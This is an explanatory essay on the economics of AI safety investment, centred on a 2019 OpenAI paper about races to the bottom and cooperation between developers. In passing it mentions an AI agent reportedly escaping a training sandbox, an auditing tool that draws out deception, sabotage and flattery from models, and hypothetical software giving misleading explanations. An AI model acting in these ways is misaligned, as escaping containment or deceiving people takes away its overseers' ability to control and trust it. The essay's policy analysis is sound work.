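# Do Market Incentives Reward or Erode AI Developers' Investment in Safety?

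## Private and public benefits of AI safety

Safety investment is the money, staff, computing power and time that an AI developer spends on making its systems less likely to cause harm. Companies such as OpenAI, Anthropic and Google test their models before release, train them to refuse dangerous requests, and pay researchers to study how they might fail. Sometimes they also delay a release, and can lose sales to rivals as a result.

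People who study the industry disagree about how this rivalry affects investment in safety. One side holds that safety is profitable because it helps companies keep customers and avoid lawsuits and damage to their reputations. Rinehart (2026), in *AI Has Been A Race to the Bottom, Towards Alignment*, even credits competition with pushing developers towards better-behaved models. The other side holds that competing companies provide too little safety because much of the benefit goes to people who never pay for it. Askell, Brundage and Hadfield (2019), then at OpenAI, made this case in *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. The two sides sometimes mean different things by "safety", and some older ideas from economics help distinguish these meanings.

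### Goods, externalities and collective action

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Public Goods* explains that economists classify goods by whether one person's use leaves less for others and whether the supplier can exclude people who have not paid. A good is private if both are true and public if neither is. Rice is a private good, and so is an hour of time on an AI chip, which only the renter can use. The usual example of a public good is national defence, which covers every resident, taxpayer or not. In AI, a published method for detecting deceptive output from a model would be a public good, since any developer can use it without leaving less for others.

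Some goods fall between private and public. A cinema can turn people away, but until the seats run out, one viewer takes nothing from another. Economists call this a club good, and access to a chatbot is roughly like it. The ability to exclude people affects who pays more than limits on capacity do, because a seller who can keep people out can charge them for access.

An externality is a cost or benefit that falls on people outside a transaction and so is not reflected in its price. Helbling (2010), in *What Are Externalities?*, a primer from the International Monetary Fund, counts externalities among the main reasons governments intervene in the economy. Bengio, Clare and colleagues (2026), in the *International AI Safety Report*, give the example of an AI system that lets people make intimate images of someone without that person's consent. The company sells the tool and the user buys it,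 but neither pays for the harm to the person in the image.

Askell and colleagues define a collective action problem as a situation in which all would be better off if all cooperated, but each believes it is in its own interest not to. AI developers may be in one now. According to *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called in September 2026 for slowing the development of AI capabilities so that safety research and institutions could catch up. Sam Altman of OpenAI, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Elon Musk soon voiced their support. Perhaps all of them would prefer a slower pace for everyone, but a company that slows down alone risks losing customers to the others.

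Public goods create this problem almost by definition. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives an example with two people and a radio station, which also works with two AI developers. Suppose a test for dangerous behaviour costs 150 to create, is worth 100 to each developer, and can be used by both once it exists. Together they value it at 200, so it is worth creating. If both pay, they split the cost and each gains 25.

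| | Developer B pays | Developer B does not pay |
|---|---|---|
| **Developer A pays** | A gains 25, B gains 25 | A loses 50, B gains 100 |
| **Developer A does not pay** | A gains 100, B loses 50 | Neither gains anything |

A does better by keeping its money whether B pays (100 against 25) or not (0 against a loss of 50). B reasons the same way, so nobody creates the test. Economists call a developer that uses the test without paying a free rider. The definition from Askell and colleagues is a little looser than this table, because a company need only expect to do better by holding back, given what it thinks the others will do. This leaves some hope, since expectations can change even if costs stay the same.

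### Four meanings of safety

Whether AI safety is a private or a public good depends on the kind of safety. The term covers at least four things: a product that works reliably for its buyer, a product that does not harm third parties, a lower risk of a catastrophe that would harm everyone, and knowledge about safety that rivals can copy.

Safety that keeps a product from failing its buyer is close to a private good. *Market Incentives for AI Safety Investment* (Tsoy, 2026) gives the example of travel agencies that use a chatbot to handle customer relations. If the chatbot gives unqualified legal advice to a customer who asks about the terms for cancelling a booking, the agency's reputation suffers. The agency therefore has a reason to train the chatbot further on its own data, or to pay the company that built the underlying model to make it safer. Strictly speaking, a safer model is more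 of a club good, because the builder's training benefits every agency that uses the model at once. But the builder can still sell that safety, because it can refuse access to agencies that do not pay. Tsoy analyzes only lower-impact errors like this one, so the paper's conclusions about market incentives do not carry over to catastrophic risks.

Buyers who can see how risky each product is compare what Shavell (2005), in *Liability for Accidents*, calls the full price, which is the price on the label plus the accident losses the buyer expects to bear. A program that costs 100 and brings expected losses of 15 has a higher full price than one that costs 108 and brings expected losses of 2, so companies compete on safety as well as on the label price. If buyers know only the average risk across the industry and cannot tell which companies' products are safer, a company in Shavell's model spends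 nothing on care unless the law makes it liable, because it could not charge more for a safer product.

Third parties harmed by a product are often not its customers, so they have no purchases to withhold. Polinsky and Shavell (2010), in *The Uneasy Case for Product Liability*, give the examples of fishermen after an oil spill and homeowners near a chemical factory that explodes. Askell and colleagues give an AI example, software that estimates the risk an accused person poses before trial. If the software is biased, the accused suffer far more than the buyer. The harm to the accused is an externality, but protecting them is not quite a public good, because the victims are particular people whom a court could in principle order the company to compensate. Some safety measures protect both buyers and third parties. Askell and colleagues cite a 2018 recall of more than 8,000 Volkswagen vehicles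 over a possible brake fault, which could have hurt pedestrians as well as the people in the car. A driver who pays for good brakes therefore also pays for some of the pedestrians' safety. A large part of the disagreement between the two sides is about how often AI safety measures protect both groups in this way.

No one can be excluded from the benefits of a lower risk of catastrophe. If a developer makes it less likely that an AI system brings down a national power grid, everyone on the grid benefits, including the developer's rivals and people who have never used its products. *Examining AI Safety as a Global Public Good* (Blomquist, Siegel and colleagues, 2025) compares this kind of safety to a stable climate and concludes that markets may provide too little of it, because the company bears the costs while everyone shares the benefits. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had already described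 reductions in existential risks (threats to humanity's survival or future) as global public goods that the market may undersupply, in a passage quoted in the forum post *X-risks are a tragedies of the commons*.

Developers would be among the victims of an AI disaster, whereas in the textbook externality a third party bears the whole cost. *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) models a disaster that strikes all the competitors alike. That gives each of them a selfish reason to be careful, as Askell and colleagues accept, though they add that companies could still give such failures too little weight. A company that considers only its own loss ignores most of the harm from a national disaster, even if the disaster destroys the company. *When Does Regulation by Insurance Work?* (2025) also suggests that, for many AI companies, falling behind competitors is probably a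 more vivid threat to survival than a rare and uncertain liability. Nor can a careful developer achieve this kind of safety alone. Blomquist and colleagues describe some public goods as "weakest link" goods, where the least careful participant sets the level for everyone, as when a disease breaks out in one country and crosses borders. Similarly, heavy spending on safety by one developer achieves little if another releases the dangerous system anyway.

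Safety knowledge is a public good because it is hard to stop others from using an idea. The best effort counts for more than the worst, since one breakthrough can serve every developer. (AI Impacts, a research group, observed in 2016 that safe AI breaks down into components of different types.) Rinehart describes a recent tool, Petri, in which an AI auditor tries to draw out deception, sabotage or flattery from another model in realistic conversations, and a separate model scores the results. Jan Leike, who leads alignment research at Anthropic, called it extremely useful for the company's internal work. So a company will pay for safety knowledge that it needs itself, even if rivals can use it later. But it has no commercial reason to consider the knowledge's value to those rivals when it decides how much research to fund.

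Companies can sometimes keep others from using their safety research. Blomquist and colleagues point out that intellectual property can restrict a technique for a time, and that the researchers and computing power behind it are fully private goods. Some safety research also makes models more capable. Interpretability, the study of what goes on inside a model, may help people both supervise the model and build a stronger one. A company has more reason to pay for that kind of research and to keep the results to itself.

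### How much a company spends

The standard account of how much to spend on preventing accidents is in Shavell's survey. Let *x* be spending on care, *p(x)* the probability of an accident at that level of spending, and *h* the harm that an accident does. The total expected cost to society is

*x + p(x)h*

and the best level of spending is the one that makes this sum smallest. Shavell assumes that each extra dollar lowers the probability by less than the dollar before it. Spending should therefore go on until the last dollar prevents exactly one dollar of expected harm.

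A profit-maximizing company does the same calculation with a smaller *h*, because it counts only the harm that comes back to it through lost sales, damages or fines. It stops spending on safety when another dollar would save the company less than a dollar, even if that dollar would save society as a whole more than a dollar.

Suppose a safety measure costs $10 million and cuts the chance of an accident by 20 percentage points. The accident would cost the company and its customers $20 million, and other people $80 million. The measure therefore prevents an expected loss of $20 million, twice what it costs. Only $4 million of that benefit goes to the company and its customers, and the company recovers the customers' share only if they notice the improvement and pay for it. The company therefore declines the measure, even if its managers are careful and well informed.

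The company would change its mind if the harm it had to count rose from 20 to 50, because preventing a fifth of that harm would be worth 10, which equals the measure's cost. The company would then have to bear 30 of the 80 in harm that currently falls on other people. If instead the whole 100 fell on customers who could see the risk, the company could collect up to 20 from them in higher prices and would buy the measure without outside pressure.

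Companies can often choose how much to spend on safety, so one that counts only part of the harm from an accident may still spend something, but too little. Suppose that spending *x* reduces the probability of an accident to 1/(1 + *x*), so that an accident is certain if the company spends nothing. If the harm is 100, the best level of spending is 9, which leaves a 10% chance of an accident. A company that counts only 20 of the harm spends about 3.5, which leaves a chance of about 22%. It can truthfully advertise its safety budget, but nobody can tell from the size of that budget alone whether it is enough.

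These calculations assume that the company cares only about profit. Askell and colleagues mostly make the same assumption, as a kind of worst case. They say they do not find it plausible, because the people who run and staff AI companies have other motives, which generally favour safety.

Pressure on companies to make their products safe usually comes from market forces, liability law and regulation. Market forces work because sales fall when customers think a product is dangerous. In the example, they can supply the 4 but none of the other people's 80. Liability law makes a company pay for harm after it happens, and it can cover harm to strangers. For this reason, Polinsky and Shavell think the case for liability is stronger for harm to strangers than for harm to customers, whose lawsuits they doubt are worth the cost for many widely sold products. Regulation can require the safety measure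 whether or not the company would profit from it. Askell and colleagues argue that all these pressures appear weaker for AI than for other industries.

Competition can change both the company's benefit from a safety measure and the measure's cost. A safer product may take sales from a rival, which raises the company's benefit above 4. A measure that delays a release may cost more than 10 if a faster rival releases first, and UChicago News' *Competition may push AI firms to favor speed over safety* describes an economic model of such a race. Neither effect gives the company the benefit of 80 that goes to other people.

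## OpenAI's 2019 argument that existing incentives fall short

People had argued that competition could make AI developers cut corners on safety, yet companies in other private markets seldom seem to do this. Amanda Askell, a philosopher by training and then a research scientist in ethics and policy at OpenAI, discussed this puzzle in *Having our cake and eating it too*, a talk at Harvard Law School in April 2019. That July, she and her OpenAI colleagues Miles Brundage and Gillian Hadfield published a fuller answer, *The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development*. Askell, Brundage and Jack Clark also wrote a shorter version for general readers, OpenAI's *Why responsible AI development needs cooperation on safety* (2019).

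Askell and colleagues argue that the usual incentives to make safe products are weaker in AI, and that competition weakens them further. They judge companies by a standard they call responsible development. A company meets it if most people would accept the risks of its system, given how severe the harm could be, and the amount of evidence behind the risk estimates. A company that releases an untested system has therefore not developed it responsibly, even if it correctly believes the system is safe. The standard covers accidents, misuse, and what they call structural risks, such as mass unemployment or damage to political institutions. It can require a company to delay a release or abandon a project.

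### What responsible development costs and earns

A responsible developer has to collect suitable data, test its system and study the likely effects on society. It may also have to settle for a weaker product or not build it at all. Askell and colleagues give the examples of a self-driving car with a capped speed and a facial recognition system that a company declines to build because it could undermine civil liberties.

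All this takes time, and the delay hurts a company if there is a first-mover advantage, a lasting gain from reaching a market or a technology before rivals. The first company can patent its inventions or keep them secret. It can also win customers who later find switching a nuisance, and secure chips, data and researchers while they are still available.

In most industries, market forces, liability law and regulation give companies reasons to accept such costs. Askell and colleagues, drawing on a long line of work in law and economics, expect these pressures to work well when the company and its buyers know how dangerous the product is and the company expects to deal with the same customers and regulators for years. Either condition can fail in any industry, and managers can also make bad decisions about risk.

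### Five reasons why the incentives are weaker in AI

Buyers of AI systems know little about how dangerous those systems are. Askell and colleagues compare AI to aviation software, which consumers also cannot evaluate. They add that neural networks, the programs behind most modern AI, make decisions that are notoriously hard to explain. Buyers who cannot see a risk will not pay less for the riskier product. Waiting to see which systems cause accidents would not protect the first victims, and some harm may be irreversible. Still, people fly safely because regulators check the software for them, so buyers' ignorance matters most where no expert can judge a product's safety on their behalf.

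AI may lack such experts, because developers and regulators also know too little. A model can receive so many different inputs that nobody can test them all, and its failures are hard to predict. An overconfident company may in good faith underspend on safety, and a regulator may be too strict or too lax. OpenAI imagines a company whose drone software meets the official criteria on failure rates. The company knows that a popular feature for explaining the software's decisions gives misleading explanations that mainly reassure users. Regulators lack the expertise to notice, and the problem continues until a catastrophe occurs.

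Measurement has improved since 2019. Rinehart quotes Jan Leike as saying of automated auditors like Petri that "for the first time we have an alignment metric to hill-climb on", meaning a score that engineers can raise step by step. If this was the first such score, Askell and colleagues' complaint was fair in 2019 and is probably somewhat weaker now. But a buyer cannot work out how much harm to expect from a product from a score for bad behaviour in simulated conversations.

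A third weakness is that much of the harm from AI falls on people who neither make nor buy it, and it may be hard to make any company pay for that harm. If AI-generated material leads people to trust online sources less, a court would struggle to work out which company owes what to whom. Future generations cannot sue today's companies or stop buying from them. Askell and colleagues also describe Microsoft's position on facial recognition, which governments or companies could use to invade privacy or suppress political speech. A developer might prefer to sell a system that nobody can misuse, but it may not recover the cost of safeguards if it is not liable for the misuse. For this reason, Microsoft called in 2018 for regulation requiring companies to invest in safeguards.

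But good AI regulation is hard to design. Regulators would need a detailed understanding of the technology, and AI companies can move abroad fairly easily, so countries might compete for them by offering laxer rules. AI systems can also act much faster than their human supervisors. Askell and colleagues give flash crashes as an example, in which automated trading makes prices collapse within moments. They warn that badly designed rules can discourage innovation and even increase the danger to the public.

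In 2019 there was little regulation aimed specifically at AI. That has changed since California passed SB 53 and New York passed the RAISE Act, both laws on the safety of advanced models. These laws may not be strong enough, and Rozenshtein and Brundage (2026) discussed their weaknesses on *Scaling Laws*, a podcast from the legal publication Lawfare.

The last reason is more speculative. Some researchers think that a single new AI system could amount to many years of ordinary progress. Askell and colleagues describe a hypothetical company whose tools for cyberattack and defence are more than a decade ahead of everyone else's. It could use them to undermine competitors or seize resources, so it would have little need to please customers. The threat of a lawsuit would not restrain it much either if an accident was catastrophic or the courts could not enforce a judgment. Safety measures would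 then have to be in place before the system was built or released. Very fast but steady progress could cause some of the same problems, because courts and regulators might not keep up.

The other four reasons do not depend on a sudden leap, so a reader who doubts that one could happen can still accept most of the argument. It is less clear how much weaker the incentives are in AI. Askell and colleagues say only that they "appear to be weaker", and support this with examples and research on other industries. They do not compare AI companies' safety spending with that of car makers or airlines.

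### How competition lowers safety spending

If a company is certain to develop a system before anyone else, Askell and colleagues expect it to invest in safety as far as customers, courts and regulators make this worthwhile. That may be too little for society, but no rival is making the company hurry.

Competition makes speed more valuable. Suppose the company has enough staff to put another $1 million into safety or speed, but not both. Safety would return $1.2 million in extra sales and avoided losses, and speed would return $1 million, so the company chooses safety. Then a rival catches up. Finishing a month earlier may now decide who comes first, so the return on speed rises to $1.5 million. The company switches to speed, although the safety work is still worth more than it costs and the danger to the public has not changed.

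When one company cuts safety to move faster, its expected place in the race improves and everyone else's gets worse, which gives the others a reason to cut as well. Askell and colleagues take this "race to the bottom" from a 2016 model by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman. If all the companies make similar cuts, they finish in much the same order as before, but with more dangerous systems. In the worst case, the cuts continue until even the winner gains almost nothing.

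OpenAI gives a hypothetical example of how this might look from inside a company. Engineers have built a very accurate image recognition model but have not adequately tested it in the real world, and they lack the testing standards to find out everything it can do. The company fears that a competitor will reach its niche first, so it releases the model and gambles that its limited tests were enough. The example about drones is also hypothetical.

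Competition can also trap companies in ways that are good for the public. In a price war, every company would earn more if they all stopped cutting prices, but customers benefit from the cuts. Cuts in safety are more like pollution, since some of the harm falls on people who had no part in the decision. Askell and colleagues therefore want companies to keep competing on research and products while all maintaining an acceptable level of safety. They do not suggest that a monopoly would solve the problem. A company that could keep out all future competitors would probably have less reason to satisfy its customers, including on safety.

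If competition has this effect, drug companies should race to the bottom too, since they gain from reaching the market early. Askell and colleagues think the most plausible explanation for why they do not is that companies in established industries already pay for more of the harm they cause, through regulation, self-regulation, liability and lost sales. Together these pressures raise the "bottom" to a level that regulators and consumers generally accept. A drug company cannot reach the market sooner by skipping trials, because regulators will not approve the drug. OpenAI adds that such rules can be good for business, since airlines benefit commercially from governments' vigilance about safety and detailed investigations of incidents.

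This explanation fits some other cases, such as nanotechnology in food, another new technology that has raised similar worries. But Askell and colleagues do not test it with data from different industries, and they acknowledge two alternatives. A strong technical lead may not be the best way to win such a race, or some unidentified factor may make cutting safety unattractive. In either case, AI companies might be less likely to race to the bottom than the argument suggests.

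### Objections to the premises

Askell and colleagues believe that many AI companies would prefer to take less risk, closer to the level that is best for society. But a company that does not believe in the dangers, or that cares more about winning, would have no interest in an agreement to slow down together, and only outside pressure would change its behaviour.

Some evidence now supports their belief. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) reported in September that AI executives and researchers increasingly see a race they cannot safely slow on their own, and are urging governments, rivals and outside institutions to impose restraint on everyone. Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, wrote that racing forward regardless of the consequences "seems absurd" once one grasps the stakes. Such statements are easy to make, though. Jacob Coxon, a researcher who announced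 that week that he was leaving Anthropic, said that neither his company nor OpenAI was acting responsibly. His criticism could describe companies caught in a race that nobody wants, or companies that would take these risks even without one.

The value of being first is also in doubt. Companies that arrive later can learn from the leader's research without paying for it, and they know more about the market and how the government will regulate it. Askell and colleagues cite research that found these advantages often outweigh those of going first. They accept this and limit their claim to "more pessimistic scenarios" with at least a moderate first-mover advantage. They say a race to the bottom is less likely if the advantage is weak or absent.

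Open-source models have consistently closed the gap to the best models within months, according to *The Great AI Game*, a paper from oiip, an Austrian institute for international affairs. Such a short lead is worth less than one that lasts for years, which seems to weaken the case for racing. However, Askell and colleagues say their analysis also applies to a race without a finishing line, in which companies compete to stay ahead. There the pressure to hurry is greatest when the gap between companies is small. Fast imitation could therefore make each lead less valuable and still keep everyone in a hurry. The incentive to race depends on how much a company can earn during those months and how many of its customers stay afterwards.

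Companies may also be wrong about what they would gain from racing. *AI as a Trojan horse race*, by the blogger worldspiritsockpuppet, argues that going fast is not clearly good even for those who do it, and that the fact that they race doesn't prove it is. Chess champions, for example, could be playing chess aggressively when all the prizes are for checkers. The post is about AI in general and does not respond to the 2019 paper. The paper's definition of a collective action problem allows for such mistakes because it depends on what each company believes. If a mistaken belief is causing the race, better information might be enough to end it.

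Another objection is that safety work may help a company move faster. A developer that finds a fault early can avoid a failed launch. Rinehart thinks the pressure to release new models has created strong incentives to build better tools for testing and aligning them. Askell and colleagues had already allowed for this in a footnote. They assume that safety work adds less to speed than the other things a company could spend money on, so it could still add something. On this view, companies in a race will keep the safety work that speeds them up and cut the rest. A more recent model of competition between AI companies, which UChicago Harris describes, still assumes that resources spent on speed cannot be spent on safety. That assumption seems to fit a long delay before release, but it fits poorly with testing that engineers need anyway to make the product work.

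Talk of a race could also help bring one about. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh (2018), in *An AI Race for Strategic Advantage*, warned that both talk of an AI race and a real race could encourage people to cut corners on safety and governance, or make conflict more likely. A developer that hears its rivals are rushing may expect them to neglect safety, and do the same to keep up. Cave and ÓhÉigeartaigh wrote more than a year before Askell and colleagues, but their warning applies to any analysis that describes AI development as a race.

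Askell and colleagues share the concern and advise people to avoid needlessly adversarial language about AI, because distrust between companies can create more distrust. They are also uneasy about their own worst-case assumption that companies care only about profit, since treating companies that way "can be self-fulfilling".

The evidence that such talk changes behaviour comes mainly from rivalry between countries. *Killer Apps* (2019), a report from the Washington think tank CNAS, warned that the perception of an arms race could prompt every country to rush out unsafe AI. Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* describes a 2025 conference in Shanghai, held just after the United States published an AI plan whose first line described a race for global dominance. A Chinese participant said the plan made things very hard for people in China who were arguing for safety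 measures. ÓhÉigeartaigh, a co-author of the research behind that article, now calls the idea of a race between the two countries for decisive advantage a "dangerous fiction". The rivalry between AI companies is real, since they compete for the same customers and researchers, but exaggerating it could still make them trust each other less.

A more direct criticism appeared in Rohin Shah's *Alignment Newsletter* in 2019. Nicholas, who summarized the paper there, thought its one-round game was too simple because the same companies will probably deal with each other repeatedly. Askell and colleagues had themselves said that repeated dealings generally make cooperation easier, so a single round is more likely to make the outlook seem too bleak than too hopeful. A comment on the newsletter noted, however, that many rounds are no better than one if companies never find out how careful their rivals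 were in earlier rounds.

### What the authors have done since

Brundage now works on ways to get this kind of information. After leaving OpenAI, where he had been senior adviser on its readiness for very advanced AI, he launched an institute called AVERI in January 2026. Kahn (2026), in *Former OpenAI policy chief creates nonprofit institute, calls for independent safety audits*, reports its guiding idea that AI companies should not be allowed to grade their own homework. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage 2026), a paper with many co-authors, says that outsiders still lack reliable ways to check whether leading developers' claims about safety and security are accurate. This is close to the 2019 complaint about what buyers and regulators know, and it suggests that the problem has outlasted seven years of published safety research and company promises. In the Lawfare interview, Brundage argued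 that auditors should examine the whole organization that builds an AI system, not just individual models.

Askell moved to Anthropic, one of OpenAI's main competitors, where she is head of personality alignment (Rozenshtein, Frazier and Askell, 2026, *Scaling Laws*). She is a lead author of *Claude's Constitution* (Askell, Carlsmith and colleagues, 2026), which sets out how Anthropic wants its Claude models to behave. *Claude's Constitution* states that a "wiser and more coordinated civilization" would probably be developing advanced AI quite differently. That fits the 2019 argument that competing companies can end up with less safety than they would choose together. But the constitution is a company document with many contributors, so it is only weak evidence of whether Askell still holds the view she defended at OpenAI.

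## The five factors that favour cooperation

Askell and colleagues do not think a race to the bottom is inevitable. Some collective action problems are easier to solve than others, depending on what each company stands to gain and what it expects its rivals to do. Askell and colleagues explain this with a game between two AI companies. A company cooperates if it keeps its investment in responsible development at an acceptable level, and defects otherwise.

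### A game with two companies

The letters in this table stand for what one company expects to gain in each case.

| | The rival cooperates | The rival defects |
|---|---|---|
| **The company cooperates** | *a* | *b* |
| **The company defects** | *c* | *d* |

Let *p* be the company's estimate of the chance that its rival will cooperate. Cooperating brings *a* with probability *p* and *b* with probability 1 − *p*. Defecting brings *c* or *d* with the same probabilities. The company does better by cooperating if

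*pa + (1 − p)b > pc + (1 − p)d*

The rival makes the same comparison with its own payoffs and estimate. In a collective action problem, neither developer finds cooperating worthwhile, even though *a* is greater than *d* for both.

Askell and colleagues identify five factors that make cooperation more attractive, and each corresponds to one term of the inequality.

| Factor | Change | Meaning |
|---|---|---|
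| High Trust | *p* rises | The company is more confident that its rival will cooperate |
| Shared Upside | *a* rises | The company gains more if both cooperate |
| Low Exposure | *b* rises | The company loses less if it cooperates alone |
| Low Advantage | *c* falls | The company gains less if it defects alone |
| Shared Downside | *d* falls | The company does worse if both defect |

(A footnote in the paper gives the directions for *b* and *c* the wrong way round. The inequality and the main text have them right.)

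### A worked example

Suppose each company gets 4 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. A company that defects alone gets 5, and its rival loses 2. If the rival cooperates with probability *p*, cooperating brings an expected 4*p* − 2(1 − *p*), or 6*p* − 2, and defecting brings 5*p* + (1 − *p*), or 4*p* + 1. Even a company certain that its rival will cooperate gets 4 by cooperating and 5 by defecting. Both companies therefore defect, and each gets 1 instead of 4.

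The next table changes these payoffs one at a time, and each row keeps the changes made in the rows above it.

| Change | *a* | *b* | *c* | *d* | Cooperation pays when |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | 4 | −2 | 5 | 1 | never |
| Buyers desert a company that cuts corners alone | 4 | −2 | 3 | 1 | *p* is above 0.75 |
| Cooperating alone costs less | 4 | 0 | 3 | 1 | *p* is above 0.5 |
| Joint cooperation brings larger gains | 6 | 0 | 3 | 1 | *p* is above 0.25 |
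| Joint defection becomes costly | 6 | 0 | 3 | −1 | always |

Once *c* falls to 3, a company does better by cooperating if it has enough trust that its rival will cooperate too. The later changes reduce how much trust the company needs. By the last row it needs none, because cooperating brings 6 instead of 3 if the rival cooperates, and 0 instead of −1 if the rival defects.

At the starting point, by contrast, no amount of trust is enough to produce cooperation, so companies' assurances to each other will achieve nothing until someone changes the payoffs.

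Trust also affects which payoffs are most worth changing, because the inequality multiplies *a* and *c* by *p*, and *b* and *d* by 1 − *p*. If a company thinks its rival has only a 20% chance of cooperating, raising *b* by 1 adds 0.8 to the expected value of cooperating, while raising *a* by 1 adds only 0.2. So when companies distrust each other, protecting them against being the only careful one encourages cooperation more than increasing the rewards of joint cooperation.

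More trust can even make a company less likely to cooperate. Askell and colleagues note that this happens in anti-coordination games, in which each company does best by doing the opposite of its rival. If we return to the starting point but joint defection now leads to an accident that costs each company 4, *d* falls from 1 to −3 and cooperation pays only if *p* is *below* 0.5. A company that thinks its rival is reckless will cooperate to avoid the accident, but one that trusts its rival to be careful will cut corners. Fear of a shared disaster is therefore not always enough to make both companies careful, and someone may also have to reduce what a company gains by defecting alone.

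### The factors in practice

OpenAI's shorter version of the paper gives examples, mostly from other industries. Companies can build trust by disclosing what they spend on safety and by developing safety benchmarks together. Risk Salon's events illustrate Shared Upside, since fraud and compliance staff from different companies all gain from sharing what they know. A European Union directive that made electronics manufacturers switch to lead-free solder is the example of Low Exposure. A manufacturer that kept using lead could not sell its products in the EU, so it was no threat to those that switched. Makers of USB connectors would gain little from breaking the standard (Low Advantage), because their plugs would not fit most devices. After the accident at the Three Mile Island nuclear plant hurt the whole industry, American nuclear companies created and paid for a private inspection body,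 the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations (INPO).

Cooperation on AI safety looks harder than it was in some of these cases. A non-standard plug fails the first time a customer tries it, but a chatbot with too little safety testing may work well for its buyer. The switch to lead-free solder depended on a law that kept violators out of the market. INPO also had government backing. Askell and colleagues say it is generally considered more successful than Responsible Care, a similar programme in the chemical industry, and suggest this may be because a government regulator can monitor INPO's work and impose meaningful sanctions.

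OpenAI recently complained of exposure. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get*, reports that the company stopped training and testing its most capable models in September after an AI agent escaped from a training sandbox, a closed environment meant to contain it. By OpenAI's own account, the pause came "at a real competitive cost", which would lower *b* in the game. On 30 November its leaders proposed that all the leading developers accept shared limits on how capable their systems become, so that cautious companies are not left behind. They did not say in their post who would check compliance or what would happen to a company that broke the limits. A rival would therefore have little new reason to trust the others and would face no stated penalty for defecting.

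Some features of an AI race make the payoffs less favourable to cooperation. When two companies are nearly level, each has more to gain by cutting corners on safety and knows the other does too. Disagreement about the risks has a similar effect. A company that sees little danger will see little downside to defecting. More cautious companies will expect it to defect, and will expect more harm if it gets ahead.

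### How customers, regulators and courts change the payoffs

Market demand can change all four payoffs. Askell and colleagues reason that buyers who pay more for safe products raise *a* and *b*, and buyers who pay less for unsafe ones lower *c* and *d*. Liability lowers *c* and *d* because a company that underinvests in safety may have to pay damages. Regulation lowers them through fines or removes the option to defect.

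A large enough penalty can take the place of trust. Suppose that, at the starting point of the worked example, a company pays a fine of 2 whenever it defects, whatever its rival does. Cooperation is then the better choice if *p* is above 0.5. If the fine is more than 3, cooperation is always the better choice. A premium of the same size that buyers paid to any careful company would have the same effect on the decision. But a company considers the penalty it expects, so if regulators catch only one defector in ten, the fine has to be more than 30 to make cooperation always the better choice.

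Companies also have a reason to build such arrangements themselves. In the example, each gains 3 when both move from defecting to cooperating, so each should be willing to pay up to 3 for an inspection scheme that makes this happen. Askell and colleagues call this gain the cooperation surplus and expect it to make companies interested in regulating themselves.

### Four strategies

Askell and colleagues propose four strategies. They think each would substantially help at least one of the factors and is unlikely to do much harm to the others.

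The first factor is correcting false beliefs. Some people in the industry may wrongly think that they can ignore safety risks, or that their interests conflict with their rivals' more than they do. Others may care too much about being ahead and too little about how much they gain in total. It also helps if companies know that their rivals share their worries. One example is the Asilomar AI Principles of 2017, whose many signatories committed to avoiding an arms race. But correcting beliefs won't change the mind of a company that really would gain by defecting, and a company that discovers its rival is less careful than it had assumed will have less reason to cooperate.

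Companies could also do research together, for example on safety benchmarks, shared datasets or defences against fake audio and video. If this makes safety cheaper, a company loses less by being careful when its rivals aren't, and gains less by cutting corners. Joint projects also show companies what their rivals are working on. Competition law, security and the difficulty of separating research from trade secrets are among the obstacles.

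A third strategy is to open more of AI development to outside scrutiny. Companies could explain their decisions about what to release, admit visitors to their laboratories, or reward outsiders who find faults in their systems. Askell and colleagues suggest that rivals open up in steps, so that none risks much at once. They do not want complete openness, which could expose private data or make systems easier to misuse. They also note that some parties to the debate over autonomous weapons have cited the difficulty of monitoring as a reason not to accept strict rules.

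Finally, governments, customers and others could reward companies that meet high standards and penalize those that do not. Rewards might include praise, money or early access to the newest computing hardware. Done well, this could help with all five factors. It is the most direct of the strategies, because it can make cooperation the better choice even for a company that would otherwise gain by defecting. It also requires the most from outsiders, who need the money or authority to provide the incentives and a reliable way to tell which companies deserve them.

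### Sharing the winnings

In a footnote, Askell and colleagues add that agreements to share the economic gains from winning could make the problem less severe. *The Windfall Clause* (O'Keefe, Flynn and colleagues, 2019) proposed one such agreement. A company would promise to give away part of any profits so large that only a transformative breakthrough in AI could produce them. It would owe nothing on profits up to 0.1% of world output, 1% of profits between 0.1% and 1%, 20% of profits between 1% and 10%, and 50% of profits above 10%.

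The promise is cheap to make while such profits are unlikely. For a company with a 1% chance of earning $5 trillion a year by 2060, O'Keefe and colleagues estimate the expected cost at about $650 million in present value. They proposed it for several reasons, such as helping people who lose their jobs to AI and reducing inequality, but preventing a race was not a main one.

Bova, Müller and Harack (2021), in *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause*, worked out what the clause might do for safety. They added it to the 2016 race model by Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman. When companies know each other's capabilities, the winner's chance of avoiding disaster in that model is

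*s = Δ/e*

up to a maximum of 1. Here *Δ* is the winner's lead in capability over the runner-up. The other term, *e*, measures how bad a company thinks it is for a rival to win, from 0 (as good as winning itself) to 1 (as bad as a disaster). With a lead of 0.3 and an *e* of 0.6, the winner has a 50% chance of avoiding disaster.

The clause makes losing less bad, because part of the prize goes to good causes whoever wins. Suppose the winner gives away half the prize, and the companies value each donated dollar at 80% of a dollar they keep. In the model, this has the same effect on behaviour as reducing *e* from 0.6 to about 0.33, so the chance of avoiding disaster rises to 90%. If an undivided prize is worth 1, the winner's expected gain rises from 0.5 to 0.81 and the loser's from 0.2 to 0.54, so both companies are better off.

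O'Keefe and colleagues' own scale requires a much smaller share. Under it, a company with $5 trillion in profits would give away $488 billion, or about a tenth. If the winner in this example gave away a tenth of the prize, the chance of avoiding disaster would rise only from 50% to about 54%. A clause strict enough to change how companies behave might therefore have to cost them much more than this one.

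Bova and colleagues suggest that the clause take effect only once every competitor has signed, so that no company has to commit alone. They find that companies have more reason to join when the race is more dangerous, and that they rarely want to withdraw once they learn who is ahead. Their proposal still assumes that the winner will pay, and they acknowledge that a company with such profits might become powerful enough to disrupt legal proceedings against it.

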